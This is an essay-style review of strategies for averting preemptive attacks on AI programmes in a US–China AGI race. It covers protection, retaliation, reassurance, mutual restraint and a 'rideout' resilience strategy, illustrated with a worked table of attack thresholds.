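Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack into protection, retaliation and reassurance. In the worked example, protection and retaliation raise the level of fear at which an attack becomes the safer choice.

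| Situation | An attack is safer if p is above |
|---|---|
| As before | 33% |
| Protection halves the chance that an attack works, to 25% | 50% |
| The threat of retaliation doubles the risk of a ruinous war, to 40% | 57% |
| Both | 73% |

**Protection** can mean spreading data centres out, hardening them against attack, hiding them or building spares. Clark quotes RAND's recommendation that AGI development should not depend on "a few vulnerable and mission-critical nodes". A country can do this without trusting its rival, which avoids the commitment problem. But hiding data centres makes any agreement harder to verify, and hardening them takes years. A rival that sees the work begin may attack before it is finished.

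Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres to be in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and their security to be weak enough for rivals to see what is going on.

The threat of retaliation works only if the attacker believes the victim would carry it out. A government that lost some data centres to sabotage might rebuild them rather than risk a nuclear war, and the attacker may foresee this. Mueller adds that the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not know whom to punish. The threat is therefore most useful against missile strikes, which are easy to trace, but Delaney considers these much less likely than cyberattacks or covert sabotage.

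Reassurance is meant to lower p. In the example, a rival that gives each of the three claims an 80 per cent chance attacks because p is 51 per cent. If it came to believe there was only a 40 per cent chance that the United States would use its advantage aggressively, p would fall to about 26 per cent and the rival would wait.

Patell and Guest explain why a country gaining power would find it difficult to make believable promises. The first obstacle, which they call the power shift problem, is a version of Fearon's commitment problem. A promise is believable if the country making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, but a country with a decisive advantage could gain so much that ordinary losses would hardly matter. Other countries might be too weak to punish it, and American voters might not object to a broken promise that seemed to benefit them. An aggressive government could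 therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one and wait until it was strong enough to break it.

They call the second obstacle the type shift problem. Even a sincere promise would not solve it, because a rival may trust the current president but not the next one, and may expect anyone's intentions to change once overwhelming power is within reach.

Measures that make aggression physically difficult are more likely to work than promises. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules that developers train their models to follow, or designing hardware so that AI systems cannot acquire certain capabilities. Delaney describes a similar rule under which an AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a successor without it. A rival would still need to check that the rule worked and that the United States had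 no secret model without it.

Patell and Guest admit that reassurance may fail if a rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure, because a small increase in its trust may then be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival expects the advantage to be temporary, the promise has to last only until the rival catches up. They answer the objection that reassurance would be a concession to an adversary by arguing that it would mainly protect the United States from a war. During the Cold War, American planners sometimes designed their nuclear forces for stability, even when other designs might have improved their chances of winning.

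Mazarr's proposal adds mutual restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He accepts that there is too little trust for the promises to be enough, so each country would also watch the other's progress closely, protect its own infrastructure and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. This investment creates a difficulty, because a rival cannot easily tell an effort to keep up from an effort to win.

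*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that would rely less on the rival's cooperation. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against whatever military capabilities a rival's AI might produce. This is meant to weaken the second premise, since a country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to go to war over it. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

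The strategy would work best if China also adopted a version of it, because American resilience does not reduce Chinese fears. Some defences could increase them. If the United States built a much better missile defence against AI-designed weapons, China might conclude that its own nuclear deterrent would soon stop working. Dispersed data centres, secure power supplies and better cybersecurity are safer choices, because they help a country survive an attack without making it much better at launching one.
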